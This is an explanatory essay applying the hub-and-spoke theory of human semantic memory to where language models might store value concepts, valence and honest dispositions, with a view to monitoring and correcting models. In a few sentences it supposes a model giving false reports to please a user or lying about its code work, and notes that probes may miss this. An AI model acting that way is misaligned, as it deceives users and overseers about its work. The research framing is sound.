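# Whether the hub-and-spoke theory of human meaning predicts where AI models store values

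## Background: the hub-and-spoke theory and how language models hold information

Neuropsychologists and cognitive scientists in Britain and the United States proposed the hub-and-spoke theory in the 2000s to explain how the human brain holds the meanings of words, objects and people. According to the theory, part of what a person knows about a thing lies in the spokes, which are brain areas that each handle one kind of information, such as sight or speech, and the rest lies in the hub, a shared region towards the front of both temporal lobes.

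Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also know what words mean, at least in the sense that they can define honesty, spot a lie in a story and explain why cruelty is wrong. The question is whether a theory of human meaning predicts where in the model that knowledge sits, since its location affects how easily people can monitor and correct it. If a model's grasp of honesty, or its tendency to act honestly, sat in one small part of the network, people could inspect and correct it there without disturbing much else. If it is spread through the network and mixed with knowledge the model needs for other work, correcting it is likely to damage other abilities, and monitoring one spot will miss cases.

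The researchers who proposed the hub-and-spoke theory made no claims about AI models. Some machine-learning researchers have borrowed the theory's vocabulary, notably for a "semantic hub hypothesis" about language models, but that hypothesis is their own. Any other implications for AI are inferences by analogy.

### Spokes, hub and control

*The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) describes two systems that work together. One represents knowledge and includes both the hub and the spokes. The other controls which part of that knowledge is used.

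For a kitchen knife, the visual spoke holds its shape and shine. The spoke for praxis, or knowing how to handle objects, holds the grip and the sawing motion. The speech spoke holds the word "knife", and other spokes hold the sound of a blade on a board and what a knife is for. The theory's original diagram also includes a spoke for valence, which is how good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, a thing registers as being, and puts it on the same footing as vision and sound. A knife on a breadboard differs from a knife in a stranger's hand mainly in valence.

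None of these is the concept of a knife. A scalpel, a butter knife and a penknife look different and call for different grips, yet someone who learns that one of them rusts will wonder whether the others do too. The hub groups them together. It exchanges signals with every spoke, so seeing a knife brings back its name and its grip. Through these exchanges, the hub comes to encode which things are alike in meaning, whatever they look or sound like. The theory's proponents first called the hub "amodal" (not tied to any one sense). Lambon Ralph switched to "transmodal" in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (2014), because other researchers had come to associate "amodal" with abstract symbols that have no roots in experience, and he thinks of the hub as distilling experience.

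He also argues that hub and spokes jointly produce a concept, and objects to the common misreading that the hub alone holds it. He cites an experiment that used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a patch of cortex. Pulses to the anterior temporal lobe slowed volunteers equally in naming animals, tools and other artefacts. Pulses to a parietal area that handles skilled actions slowed only the naming of man-made things that people pick up and use. Naming a tool such as a knife therefore depends on both areas, while naming an animal such as a zebra depends only on the anterior temporal lobe.

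Lambon Ralph argues that a hub is needed even if the spokes hold every feature of a knife, because features combine in ways that no list of them captures. He compares features to ingredients. Croissants and buttered crumpets contain the same ingredients, so a baker needs the recipe to make one rather than the other. The members of a category may also have no single feature in common. For example, four things with the features ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD clearly belong together, though no feature appears in all four. A network that links features directly to categories fails when no weighted sum of features separates members from non-members. An extra layer in between solves this problem because it can re-describe the features before sorting them.

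This argument is about computation, so it applies to any network that learns concepts from scattered features. It does not require that there be only one extra layer, or that the layer be in one place. The case for one location came from patients with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease of the anterior temporal lobes that erodes knowledge of almost every kind of concept.

According to Lambon Ralph and colleagues, however, the hub's function varies gradually, without sharp borders. Its centre, on the lower outer side of the anterior temporal lobe, responds to meaning regardless of the form of the input. Regions nearer the midline of the brain respond somewhat more to pictures and concrete things, upper regions to spoken words and abstract ideas, and the tip of the lobe to social concepts. They attribute this gradient to differences in connectivity. Each part of the hub is influenced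 most by the spokes to which it is most strongly connected, and the tip has strong links to networks for emotion and social life. Honesty and loyalty are both abstract and social, so the gradient may be relevant to values, but Lambon Ralph and colleagues list abstract, emotional and social concepts among the questions for future work.

The hub's code may also be hard to read. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* combined simulations with recordings from electrodes on the surface of patients' brains to study how the brain represents whether a pictured thing is animate. The code had stable, feature-like elements towards the back of the temporal lobe, but towards the front it changed rapidly and nonlinearly while the person was still processing the picture. A search there for one fixed pattern that means "animal" would therefore find only part of the code.

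Semantic control is the set of processes that bring forward the useful property of a concept and hold the others back. For example, someone making a cheese and chutney sandwich might use the same knife to open the packet, cut the bread, spread butter, slice cheese and scoop chutney. Cutting is the property of a knife that people name first, but it is often the wrong one for the step, and scooping chutney requires using the knife as a spoon. Lambon Ralph and colleagues place semantic control in a network of prefrontal, posterior temporal and parietal areas, largely separate from the areas that hold the knowledge.

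People with damage to that network still have their knowledge but cannot direct how they use it. They often fail to name a tiger when shown one. Many find the word if given the sound "t" as a hint, and many say "lion" if given the sound "l". Neither hint has an effect on patients with semantic dementia, because their knowledge itself has decayed.

Simulations suggest why a brain would keep the two systems separate. A hub with no direct link to the current task learns what holds across tasks, such as that canaries, like other birds, lay eggs. A second layer then combines information from the hub with the current task to pick out what is relevant, such as the canary's yellow colour for someone trying to spot it or its hopping for someone trying to catch it. When modellers fed information about both task and perception into a single hub, the network did not form this context-free knowledge in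 the same way.

### Two rival accounts

Distributed-only theories have spokes but no hub. Lambon Ralph traces them to the neurologists Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert, who thought a concept was the joint activity of linked memory traces in sensory, motor and language areas. On this view, the taste of an apple activates memories of its colour, its name, its seeds and how to peel it, without a hub. Many current theories of "embodied" cognition descend from this idea, and brain imaging supports much of it, since knowledge of how things move or sound does engage the areas for motion and hearing. But Wernicke and Meynert also predicted from their model that only damage across the whole cortex could destroy concepts as such. The selective loss of conceptual knowledge after damage to the anterior temporal lobes contradicts this prediction.

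The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed many meeting points, which he called convergence zones, instead of one. *The Brain Binds Entities and Events by Multiregional Activation from Convergence Zones* (Damasio, 1989) starts from the fact that the properties of a single thing lie in widely separated regions, so something has to bring them together. A convergence zone does this without holding the properties. *Cortical Systems for Retrieval of Concrete Knowledge* (Damasio and Damasio) describes these zones as keeping records of combinations. When one becomes active, it sets off the separate regions whose joint activity makes up the memory of a face or a hammer. In Big Think's *How Memory Works*, Damasio says the brain records which things occurred together and rebuilds the event from that record. Damasio and Damasio's patient Boswell, who had extensive damage to both temporal lobes, could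 not call up his wife's face but could still picture a generic face, a nose or any colour. He could no longer retrieve that particular combination, although its parts survived. Damasio and Damasio conclude that being able to access knowledge from a region is different from having that knowledge represented there.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues answer that a bare pointer doesn't record similarity, so it cannot explain why people apply what they know about one knife to another. Separate zones for separate categories also fit poorly with a disease that impairs nearly all categories at once. The two camps have since moved closer. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* describes a later proposal by Jeffrey Binder in which convergence zones hold a compressed summary of the information they combine. The two camps still disagree about how many such regions there are and how much meaning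 each one carries.

Brain scans have not settled how many hubs there are. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, showed six people more than 8,000 pictures and captions each, and trained decoders to work out from brain activity which scene a person was seeing or reading about. Patterns common to pictures and captions appeared across a wide network, mostly in the left hemisphere, that included nearly every region earlier researchers had proposed. This seems to count against a single hub but does not rule one out, because a decoder shows only that information is readable in a region. If a hub sends activity back out to the spokes, as the theory proposes, shared patterns should be readable in many regions that do not produce them. The same difficulty arises with language models, where researchers can read and alter every number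 in the network.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This first vector encodes the token and its position in the text (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

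Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each token has its own. A layer does not replace the stream: it reads it, computes something and adds the result. With h for the stream as it enters a layer, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a formula that comes to two steps, leaving aside some rescaling of the numbers:

m = h + Attn(h)

next h = m + MLP(m)

Attn stands for attention, the part that moves information between tokens. In "The knife my grandmother kept in the drawer was blunt", attention can carry something about the knife to the position of "blunt". It looks only backwards, at the current token and earlier ones. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, and it works within one token's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, to routers, and gives the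 MLPs the work of combining and enriching what the heads bring in. The MLP is simple enough to write down, as *Tracr* (2023) does:

MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂

W₁ and W₂ are large tables of numbers that the model learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in σ(xW₁) is the activity of one MLP neuron. Each neuron's column of W₁ determines which pattern in the stream activates it, and its row of W₂ determines what it adds to the stream when active.

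The learned tables are the model's weights, which stay the same from one text to the next unless someone trains or edits the model. The activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular text, so they change with the text. Weights roughly correspond to the strengths of the connections between neurons in a brain, and activations to the neurons' firing at a given moment.

In the hub-and-spoke theory, the hub is a stage at which a learned code for meaning appears. Its nearest counterpart in a language model would be a run of layers in which the contents of the residual stream depend more on what the input means than on its wording or language. Whether models have such layers is a question for experiments. The residual stream itself is not a hub in this sense, even though every component reads from it and writes to it. It is a channel that engineers built in, it is present in untrained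 models too, and it computes nothing by itself.

Two features of the transformer's design are reasons to be cautious about the analogy. Attention mixes context into each token's stream from the first layer onwards. This resembles the arrangement that worked badly in the simulations of semantic control, though a transformer has many layers in which to separate knowledge from context again. Information also takes more complicated routes than from spoke to hub and back. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) traced the connections among all the heads, neurons and other components of several models, and found that attention heads communicate across many layers and form communities.

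### Reading and changing a model's activity

A vector is also a point in a space with very many dimensions, and much of the work on values in models relies on the idea that a property can vary along a straight line in that space. Such a line is a direction. If d is a vector of length one that points along it, then

s = d·h

is a single number for how far the activity h lies in that direction. If d ran from calm text to angry text, a furious letter would give a high s.

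A feature is an interpretable component of the activity. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a small number of active parts:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Most of the strengths f are zero for any given text. Researchers guess what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which its strength is high.

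A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains, on labelled examples, to read a property from the activity. A common form is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w and b come from the training of the probe and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Steering adds a direction to the activity, to see whether behaviour changes:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. Ablation switches something off, as a lesion does in a brain. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract whatever part of the activity lies along it:

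h′ = h − (d·h)d

To ablate a neuron, they set its activity to zero.

These methods support different conclusions. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, because the person who trained the probe chose what to look for. Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour, but a large α may push the activity into states that no ordinary text produces. If ablating a part of the model removes a behaviour, that is good evidence that the model was relying on that part. It is weaker evidence against such reliance when the behaviour stays the same, since another part may have compensated.

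### Stored in the weights, readable in the activity

Asking where a model stores honesty means asking both which weights hold the information and at which layer and token someone could read it from the model's activity during processing. The weights that hold it are the learned numbers that would have to change for the model to lose it.

Where a model stores information in its weights can differ widely from where that information appears in its activity. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) expresses the stream after any layer as the initial vector plus everything the components have added so far. Suppose an MLP in layer 10 adds the information that a certain city is in France. A probe may find it in layers 10, 20 and 30 because the stream carries it along, although the weights that supplied it are all in layer 10. When the text is about bread, those weights still hold the fact, but the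 activity may contain no trace of it. Activity can also carry information that the weights don't store. If a user mentions that her name is Maria, the later activity carries the name, but no weight stores the fact that it is hers.

One piece of information can also have more than one source. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that an attention head in layer 3 can draw only on the layer-3 streams of earlier tokens. It cannot use information computed in those streams at layer 20, so it may have to compute the same information itself. Someone who found and edited one of the two sources would leave the other intact.

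Brain researchers use a different method for each of the same two questions. Studies of brain damage show which tissue a piece of knowledge depends on, and scans show where activity carries it. Damasio and Damasio's distinction between access and representation does not correspond to this division, because destroying a pointer to knowledge can have the same outward effects as destroying the store itself.

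### Three things that "value" can mean

A retired intelligence officer whose service abandoned him might still know exactly what loyalty is and be able to tell it from obedience and friendship, so he has the value concept. He might now dislike the word, so its valence for him is negative. He might still refuse to betray a former colleague for any sum, which reflects a value disposition: a tendency to choose and act in line with a value, whatever one knows or feels about it. The colleague might define loyalty just as well and like the word, but betray him for money.

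The concept, valence and disposition each need a different test in a language model. Asking a model to explain honesty tests the concept. Asking whether an honest act in a story was good or bad tests valence, which here means only how the model represents the act and doesn't assume that the model feels anything. Testing the disposition requires putting the model in a situation where a false report would please the user and seeing what it writes. A model can pass the first two tests and fail the third. For the same reason, a probe trained on passages about honesty may detect honesty as a topic but fail to detect when the model lies about its work on a piece of code.

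The hub-and-spoke theory applies unequally to value concepts, valence and dispositions. It is a theory of concepts, so it covers value concepts, though its proponents regard their work on abstract and social concepts as unfinished. Valence is one spoke among several. The theory offers much less on dispositions, because semantic control selects the knowledge that suits a task but doesn't explain which tasks a person takes on or refuses.

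## Theory and simulation: what the hub-and-spoke account predicts about values

The case for a hub rests partly on computer simulations. Researchers trained small neural networks to connect the appearance of things with their names and descriptions, then damaged the networks. A language model is also a network that learns from scattered evidence, so these simulations are a good starting point for working out what the theory would predict about its values.

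### Why direct links are not enough

A pear is shaped more like a light bulb than like an orange. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026) use this example in *Controlled Semantic Cognition* to show that a person must combine shape with taste, smell and texture to treat pears and oranges as the same kind of thing. Names are no better a guide, since "pear" sounds like "bear". A network with only direct links between the senses tends to apply what it learns about a pear to things that look like pears or have similar-sounding names.

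People also learn different facts about a thing at different times. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, point out that a bird laying an egg is not flying, and that people may learn about birds' hollow bones only in a science class. If every input feeds one intermediate layer, each experience adjusts the same connections. The layer can then form a pattern for birds that links facts no one has encountered at the same time.

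Such a layer seems at least as necessary for values as for pears. Handing back a lost wallet and admitting a mistake in an email are both honest, but they have no shape or sound in common. They tend to appear in text alongside the same words, though, and language models learn from that kind of evidence. *Concepts, Control, and Context* describes a network with a single hub that learned partly from which words and objects occur together. It reports that the hub encoded both categories and associations, and could match associated items that shared no sensory or motor properties. A hub can therefore learn relationships in meaning that the senses do not reveal.

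### The original network

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, built the original hub-and-spoke network. It has two spokes. Each visual unit stands for a visible property, such as being round or having limbs. Each verbal unit stands for a name or a statement, such as "can fly" or "lives in Africa". Between the spokes is a layer of hidden units, which is the hub. The spokes have no direct connection to each other, so a picture can bring up a name only through the hub. Connections run both ways, and each unit repeatedly updates its activity:

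a = sigmoid(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … − 2)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of the units that feed into it, and the w's are the connection strengths. Subtracting 2 keeps a unit's activity low when it receives no input. The updates continue until the activity settles.

To make the network's training data realistic, the researchers used 20 people's descriptions of 62 things and eight people's drawings of a similar set. They then made up 48 objects, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. As in the descriptions and drawings, the animals shared many features and the man-made objects shared few.

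On each training trial the network received a name, a picture or a description and had to produce everything else about the object. The training procedure then changed every connection slightly to reduce the errors. After 400 passes through the material, every visual and verbal unit came within 0.05 of its correct value.

Rogers and colleagues did not specify any patterns for the hub, and the network arrived at a grouping that neither spoke contained. Fruits stood apart from both animals and man-made objects in the descriptions, but were mixed in with man-made objects in the pictures. In the hub, they formed their own group, much closer to man-made objects than to animals. No hidden unit stood for a feature such as having eyes. The researchers argue that the units count as semantic only because their function is to link appearances with words. By analogy, a language model could have a hub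 without having a neuron for honesty.

### What damage does

To imitate semantic dementia, Rogers and colleagues removed connections at random from a network in which every connection ran into, out of or within the hub. They removed 10, 20, 25 or 35 per cent of the connections, averaged the network's results over 100 random lesions at each level, and compared them with those of patients with increasingly severe dementia.

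As damage increased, the network first lost the distinctions between similar objects, rather than losing objects one at a time. Rogers and colleagues explain its errors with the example of a zebra. An intact network produces "zebra" only when the hub's activity is very close to the zebra pattern. After moderate damage the activity drifts, and the features that set a zebra apart, such as its stripes, drop out. Feedback between hub and spokes then pulls the activity towards the pattern for a horse, and the network gives the wrong name. After heavier damage whole groups of animals merge, so the network gives no name or a general one such as "animal". The network never produced a completely unrelated name.

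When the damaged network sorted things into categories, the broad division between living and man-made survived better than the finer ones, except for fruits. The network often sorted fruits as man-made because they lay close to man-made objects in the hub, and patients made the same error with pictures. But in simulated drawings, the network left out more features of man-made objects than of animals, a difference the patients did not show.

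Rogers and colleagues did not vary how often each object appeared in training. Their simulation therefore shows that specific and atypical knowledge is fragile, but not that rare concepts are lost first. They expected rarity to matter too, as it does in patients. In *Semantic Cognition* (2009), McClelland, Rogers and colleagues describe a related network trained on dogs ten times as often as on each of four other four-legged animals. Partway through training, when the network could not yet distinguish these animals, it tended to label a goat "dog". It represented all five animals with one pattern, so "dog" was the best guess because it was right 10 times out of 14. The network made this error while learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effects of damage.

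The pattern of loss also depends on whether the network is retrained after the damage. According to Lambon Ralph and colleagues, gradual damage to a simulated hub impaired all categories. When modellers damaged the hub all at once and then retrained the network, it did better on man-made objects than on animals, because animals are so alike that they were hard to distinguish with a smaller hub. Engineers who remove something from a language model may also train it further. If a selective loss appeared only after that training, it would not show that the model had stored the lost knowledge separately.

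### One hub or several

Explaining some patients' symptoms seems to require more than one store of meaning. People with optic aphasia have trouble naming objects they see, although they can often show how to use them. *Systematicity and Specialization in Semantics* (McGuire and Plaut, 1997) discusses a patient who named 46 per cent of objects by sight but 75 per cent by touch, and who mimed the use of 75 per cent of the objects he saw. One explanation is that the brain has separate visual and verbal stores of meaning, and that his had become disconnected.

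McGuire and Plaut showed that a network with one shared layer could produce this kind of deficit. A cup's handle suggests how to hold it, but nothing about its appearance suggests the word "cup". They trained a simple network either to reproduce its input, so that similar inputs led to similar outputs, or to learn arbitrary pairs. After they removed 10 per cent of the connections into the hidden layer, the network was right 87 per cent of the time on the first task, but only 3.7 per cent on the second. So even if there is only one store, naming may fail first because names are arbitrary.

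Plaut (2002), in *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics*, took a middle position between one store and many. He gave a shared layer a bias towards short connections, and the layer became specialized without dividing into compartments. As Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe the result, units in the middle of the layer contributed equally to every task, while those near the visual spoke contributed to every task but somewhat more to visual ones, such as naming pictures.

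Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph compared seven designs. All had the same number of hidden units and connections and learned 16 items, each with features in three artificial senses. The researchers calculated how similar every pair of items was across all three senses, then correlated these similarities with those in each hidden layer. A network's score was the highest of these correlations. The researchers first trained the networks to produce all of an item's features, and then only those a task called for. The table gives approximate differences in score.

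| Change in design | Without a task signal | With a task signal |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hubs that each join two senses to a network with none | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Replacing those hubs with one shared hub | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| Adding a layer between the senses and the shared hub | no clear difference | +0.14 |
| Making the senses meet in pairs before the shared hub | −0.18 | −0.37 |

The best design had one deep hub and a few shortcut connections between the senses and the hub. Task signals worked best when they acted on the outer layers rather than the hub. Jackson and colleagues chose this design for its score alone, without regard to the brain. Yet *How does our brain help us understand and interact with the world* (2021), from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, reports that damaging the model in different ways produced problems like those seen in stroke or dementia.

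These results support a single hub, with two qualifications. First, all seven designs learned the required answers, and the one without a hub learned fastest. But its internal patterns reflected overall similarity less well, and it was worse at carrying newly learned information over to other contexts. A language model that answers questions about honesty correctly may therefore lack a hub. Second, the researchers designed the items so that similarity across the senses differed strongly from similarity within any one sense. A hub helps less when the surface of the input already indicates the meaning, as it may when a text uses the word "honest".

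### From objects to values

None of these simulations tested knowledge of values. The theory's diagram shows valence as a spoke, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues say that concepts include "affective components". *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* also lists affective information as something spokes process. But Lambon Ralph and colleagues leave abstract, emotional and social concepts such as honesty for future research. The five predictions below therefore extend the theory to concepts for which it has not yet been worked out, and to a different kind of network.

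### Prediction 1: a value concept is represented alike across languages and modalities

In the 2004 network, a picture of a canary and the word "canary" produce similar patterns of activity in the hub. A language model with a hub should have consecutive layers where the English and Hindi words for honesty produce similar activity. If the model also accepts images, a picture of someone returning a wallet should produce similar activity in those layers.

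The similarity has to be judged against alternatives. If the English word for honesty were closer to the English word for loyalty than to the Hindi word for honesty in every layer, that would count against the prediction. Distributed-only theories predict that forms that often occur together, such as photographs and captions, will match each other, but that no stage will serve all forms. The convergence-zone account predicts several places where forms meet, which in the original version would point to stored details without recording which values are alike.

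### Prediction 2: an intervention found in one form of input works in another

If a model uses the same representation for every kind of input, changing that representation should affect how it responds to all of them. Suppose researchers use English text to find a direction for honesty. Steering the model along that direction at the shared stage should also change how it responds to French text or pictures. This prediction is a stricter test than the first, because two patterns can look alike without the model using them in the same way.

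The effects need not be equally strong across forms of input. The damaged 2004 network sorted pictures better than words, because things that look alike often have related meanings, while names are arbitrary. The intervention also has to be at the shared stage, since an earlier change may affect only one form. A direction that, at every layer, had a strong effect in English and none in French would count against the prediction. Distributed-only theories predict that each form will need its own intervention, with some transfer between closely linked forms. The convergence-zone account predicts that an intervention will carry over only among forms that meet at the same zone.

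### Prediction 3: damage to the shared stage degrades many concepts

The theory predicts that ablating parts of the hub will blur many concepts, starting with rare and atypical ones, rather than cleanly delete one value. A damaged model should confuse loyalty with obedience long before it confuses animals with furniture. Whistleblowing might be the counterpart of fruit in the simulation. It is an honest act that resembles betrayal, so a damaged model might classify it as betrayal.

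"Honest" and "dishonest" appear in similar sentences, so a network that learns from text may represent them as close neighbours. Damage might then make the network confuse the two, which could be a worse error than calling a zebra a horse.

The prediction would fail if researchers could ablate part of the shared stage and remove honesty while leaving fairness, loyalty and rare words intact. It would also count against the prediction if common and rare concepts declined at the same rate. Researchers would need to test the model before any retraining, for the reason given above. Distributed-only theories predict that local damage will remove one kind of information from many concepts, and that only widespread damage will destroy whole concepts. On the convergence-zone account, losing one zone could block access to one category while its parts survive, just as Damasio and Damasio's patient Boswell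 could picture a nose but not his wife's face. Removing one value without harming the others would therefore favour convergence zones over a hub.

### Prediction 4: value concept, valence and value disposition can come apart

If valence is a spoke, damage to it should leave a model able to define cruelty but worse at judging whether a cruel act is bad. Damage to the hub should leave the model worse at defining cruelty but still able to judge simple cases, where a scream or an insult is enough to signal that something is bad. The theory makes few predictions about dispositions, and it gives no reason to expect that a system that represents the meaning of honesty will act honestly.

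The separation should be partial, because the hub and spokes produce concepts together. Rogers and colleagues expected that cutting their network's visual connections would impair even purely verbal tasks, because the hub needs feedback from both spokes to keep its activity stable. The prediction would be weakened if every intervention changed a model's knowledge of honesty, its judgement of honest acts and its own honesty by the same amount.

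Distributed-only and convergence-zone theories also allow valence to separate from the rest of a concept, so finding that separation would not by itself favour a hub. A model that had lost the concept of honesty but still handled words, images and valence normally would be stronger evidence. The loss can be explained as damage to a hub. It is harder to explain under a distributed-only theory, in which the concept is only the linked activity of the parts that handle words, images and valence.

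### Prediction 5: specialization for value concepts is gradual

Lambon Ralph and colleagues use Plaut's idea to explain the gradient in the anterior temporal lobes, whose tip responds somewhat more to social concepts. By analogy, some parts of a model may contribute more than others to concepts like honesty and loyalty, but those parts should also contribute to other concepts, and the contribution to values should decrease gradually from part to part.

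A small set of components that handled only value concepts would count against the hub-and-spoke account. It would fit accounts in which the brain has separate systems for different domains, or a convergence zone dedicated to values. Distributed-only theories hold that areas specialize by kind of information, so they predict an area for valence but no central area for value concepts.

### How a transformer differs from the simulated hub

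In the 2004 network, a picture can reach a name only through the hub. A transformer has no such built-in bottleneck. Its residual stream has the same width at every layer and can carry wording forward alongside meaning, so the design doesn't force different languages into a shared code. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga report that adding hubs for pairs of senses spoils the benefit of a shared hub, because the network can then do some tasks without it. A transformer has many such alternative routes.

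The "shortcuts" in the best simulated design also differ from a residual stream. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga compare them with the skip connections of deep networks, which carry a layer's entire output forward, but the shortcuts join only a few pairs of units, through learned weights. A transformer may still develop a shared code because sharing saves capacity, but the simulations do not show that it must. This makes Predictions 1 and 2 less secure for models than for brains.

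The simulated hub also exchanges signals with its spokes until the activity settles, whereas a transformer's layers process each token once, from first to last. This feedback pulled the zebra towards the horse. Without it, a damaged transformer's errors might be less orderly than Prediction 3 suggests, although it should still confuse concepts more easily when their activity is similar.

Wiring length does not constrain a transformer. The gradual specialization in Plaut's simulation came from a bias towards short connections, but every neuron in a transformer layer can read the whole residual stream, with no penalty for distance. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, would not change the output. Gradual specialization could still appear across layers, or in how strongly different components respond to values, but it would need a different cause, so it would only weakly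 support the theory.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge of what honesty means. They then train it on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, which affects whether it behaves honestly. These separate stages are a reason to expect the split between concept and disposition in Prediction 4, whether or not the model has a hub. But both stages can change the same weights, and the second can build on concepts the model already has. The second stage might tie the model's behaviour to its concept of honesty, or only to the kinds of answer that raters prefer.

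## What semantic dementia shows about a shared store of concepts

In 1975 the British neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who were losing their knowledge of objects and words, although they spoke well and remembered recent events. Doctors could diagnose only a dementia of unknown origin. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, writes that the three probably had what neurologists now call semantic dementia. They lost the specific features of a thing's meaning before the general ones, and larger groups of patients have since shown the same pattern.

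People with the disease can still hold a conversation. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, give the example of a patient who, when asked about comprehension, replies in a grammatical sentence that they don't know what comprehension is. Patients also struggle with tasks that use pictures instead of words, such as choosing which two pictured objects belong together. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, describe a loss that affects all kinds of concepts and shows up in every form of testing. A patient who no longer understands a word is therefore likely to struggle with a picture of the thing, its sound and its use. Social concepts decline about as much as others, according to *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia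 and after anterior temporal lobe resection*. Perception, attention, reasoning and grammar stay normal or nearly so until late in the disease.

Memory for recent events also holds up fairly well, but it is hard to measure separately from knowledge of words. Rouse, Ramanan and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage*, tested 16 patients. On a test of reasoning with visual patterns, the patients averaged 8.8 out of 12 and healthy volunteers 10.4, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the memory part of a general cognitive test, the patients averaged 10.6 out of 26 and the volunteers 25. That part relies heavily on words and names, so a person who remembers yesterday well could still score badly because they no longer know what the words mean.

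### What goes first

Anand and colleagues cite a patient who named the same pictures on four occasions over a year and a half. The patient called the elephant "elephant" the first time, "horse" the second and third times, and "animal" the last time. The patient called the chicken "chicken" the first two times, then "bird", then "animal".

Anand and colleagues reversed the task and asked 19 patients to draw things from their spoken names. One patient drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but a year later drew it with four legs. Another patient's drawings of a horse lost the mane and then the tail, until the horse looked much like the patient's cat, apart from its size. A third patient drew an aeroplane with four wings that looked just like the legs on their tiger.

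The word "duck" and a drawing of a duck share only their meaning. If naming and drawing decline in the same way, both probably depend on whatever the disease is destroying. But the drawings illustrate the decline and don't measure it. Patients drew different things, because examiners asked for rarer and rarer animals until a patient no longer knew the word. Only three patients made drawings at three stages of the illness.

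Rare animals also tend to be atypical, which makes it hard to tell which property causes patients' errors. Rogers and colleagues separated the two with a set of 86 items. Some groups of items were equally familiar but differed in how typical they were of their category. Other items came in pairs of the same kind, one more familiar than the other, such as cheddar and brie. Patients with semantic dementia named typical things better than equally familiar atypical ones, whereas healthy people named the atypical ones better. The patients also named familiar things better than unfamiliar ones.

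The results changed when patients only had to sort pictures into groups, such as land, water and air animals. Familiarity then had no effect, but typicality still mattered. After setting aside the items that healthy volunteers disagreed about, Rogers and colleagues found that patients correctly sorted 91 per cent of the highly and moderately typical things, but only 64 per cent of the atypical ones, compared with 98 per cent of the atypical ones for healthy volunteers.

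Rogers and colleagues explain this by saying the tasks differ in how precise a representation they need. A blurred representation of a panther may no longer distinguish it from a lion, but will still distinguish it from a fish. A jellyfish has no eyes, fins or tail, so it is less like other sea animals and more like a plant. A little blurring is therefore enough to put it in the wrong group.

This refines Prediction 3, that damage to a shared stage in a language model would affect rare and atypical concepts first. A damaged model might classify "probity" as a virtue as reliably as it does "honesty", yet be unable to tell probity from prudence. Researchers who tested it only on broad categories would wrongly conclude that rare value concepts had survived. Atypical cases such as whistleblowing might reveal the damage even in a broad sorting task.

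### When the knowledge survives

A low score alone does not show that a patient has lost knowledge. Patients with semantic aphasia, which follows strokes in the left hemisphere, sorted 69 per cent of the same atypical things correctly, close to the score of patients with semantic dementia. But their strokes usually spare the underside of the anterior temporal lobe, as *The role of the right hemisphere in semantic control* notes, and damage areas that select which knowledge to use.

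The two conditions are easier to tell apart when the same patient takes several tests. Someone with semantic dementia tends to fail on the same items each time. Someone with semantic aphasia may understand a word in one test and miss it in the next. *Brain and Language* reports that these patients perform consistently only when the task's demands stay the same. Hints also help patients with semantic aphasia, as with the tiger and the sound "t". *The role of the right hemisphere in semantic control* suggests that a hint activates the relevant features in advance, so fewer other answers compete with the right one. A misleading hint strengthens the competing answers.

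Patients with semantic aphasia and patients with semantic dementia also make different mistakes. A patient with semantic aphasia may call a squirrel "nuts", which shows that some knowledge of squirrels remains. Patients with semantic dementia more often give no answer or one that is too general. In earlier tests, the patients with semantic aphasia named about 33 per cent of pictures correctly, however familiar the objects were. Rogers and colleagues suggest that familiarity didn't help because common words have more competing meanings. "Bird", for instance, is also British slang for a woman. When the task called for specific names, which have fewer other meanings, familiarity helped the patients with semantic aphasia as much as it helped those with semantic dementia.

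The contrast supports the theory's separation of knowledge from control, although *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* reports that no existing account explains every symptom of patients who have trouble retrieving what they know. The contrast also suggests a check for experiments on language models. If a model can no longer explain loyalty after an ablation, researchers could rephrase the question or give it a hint. A correct answer would mean that the ablation had disrupted the model's use of the concept without removing it.

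### Disrupting the hub for a few seconds

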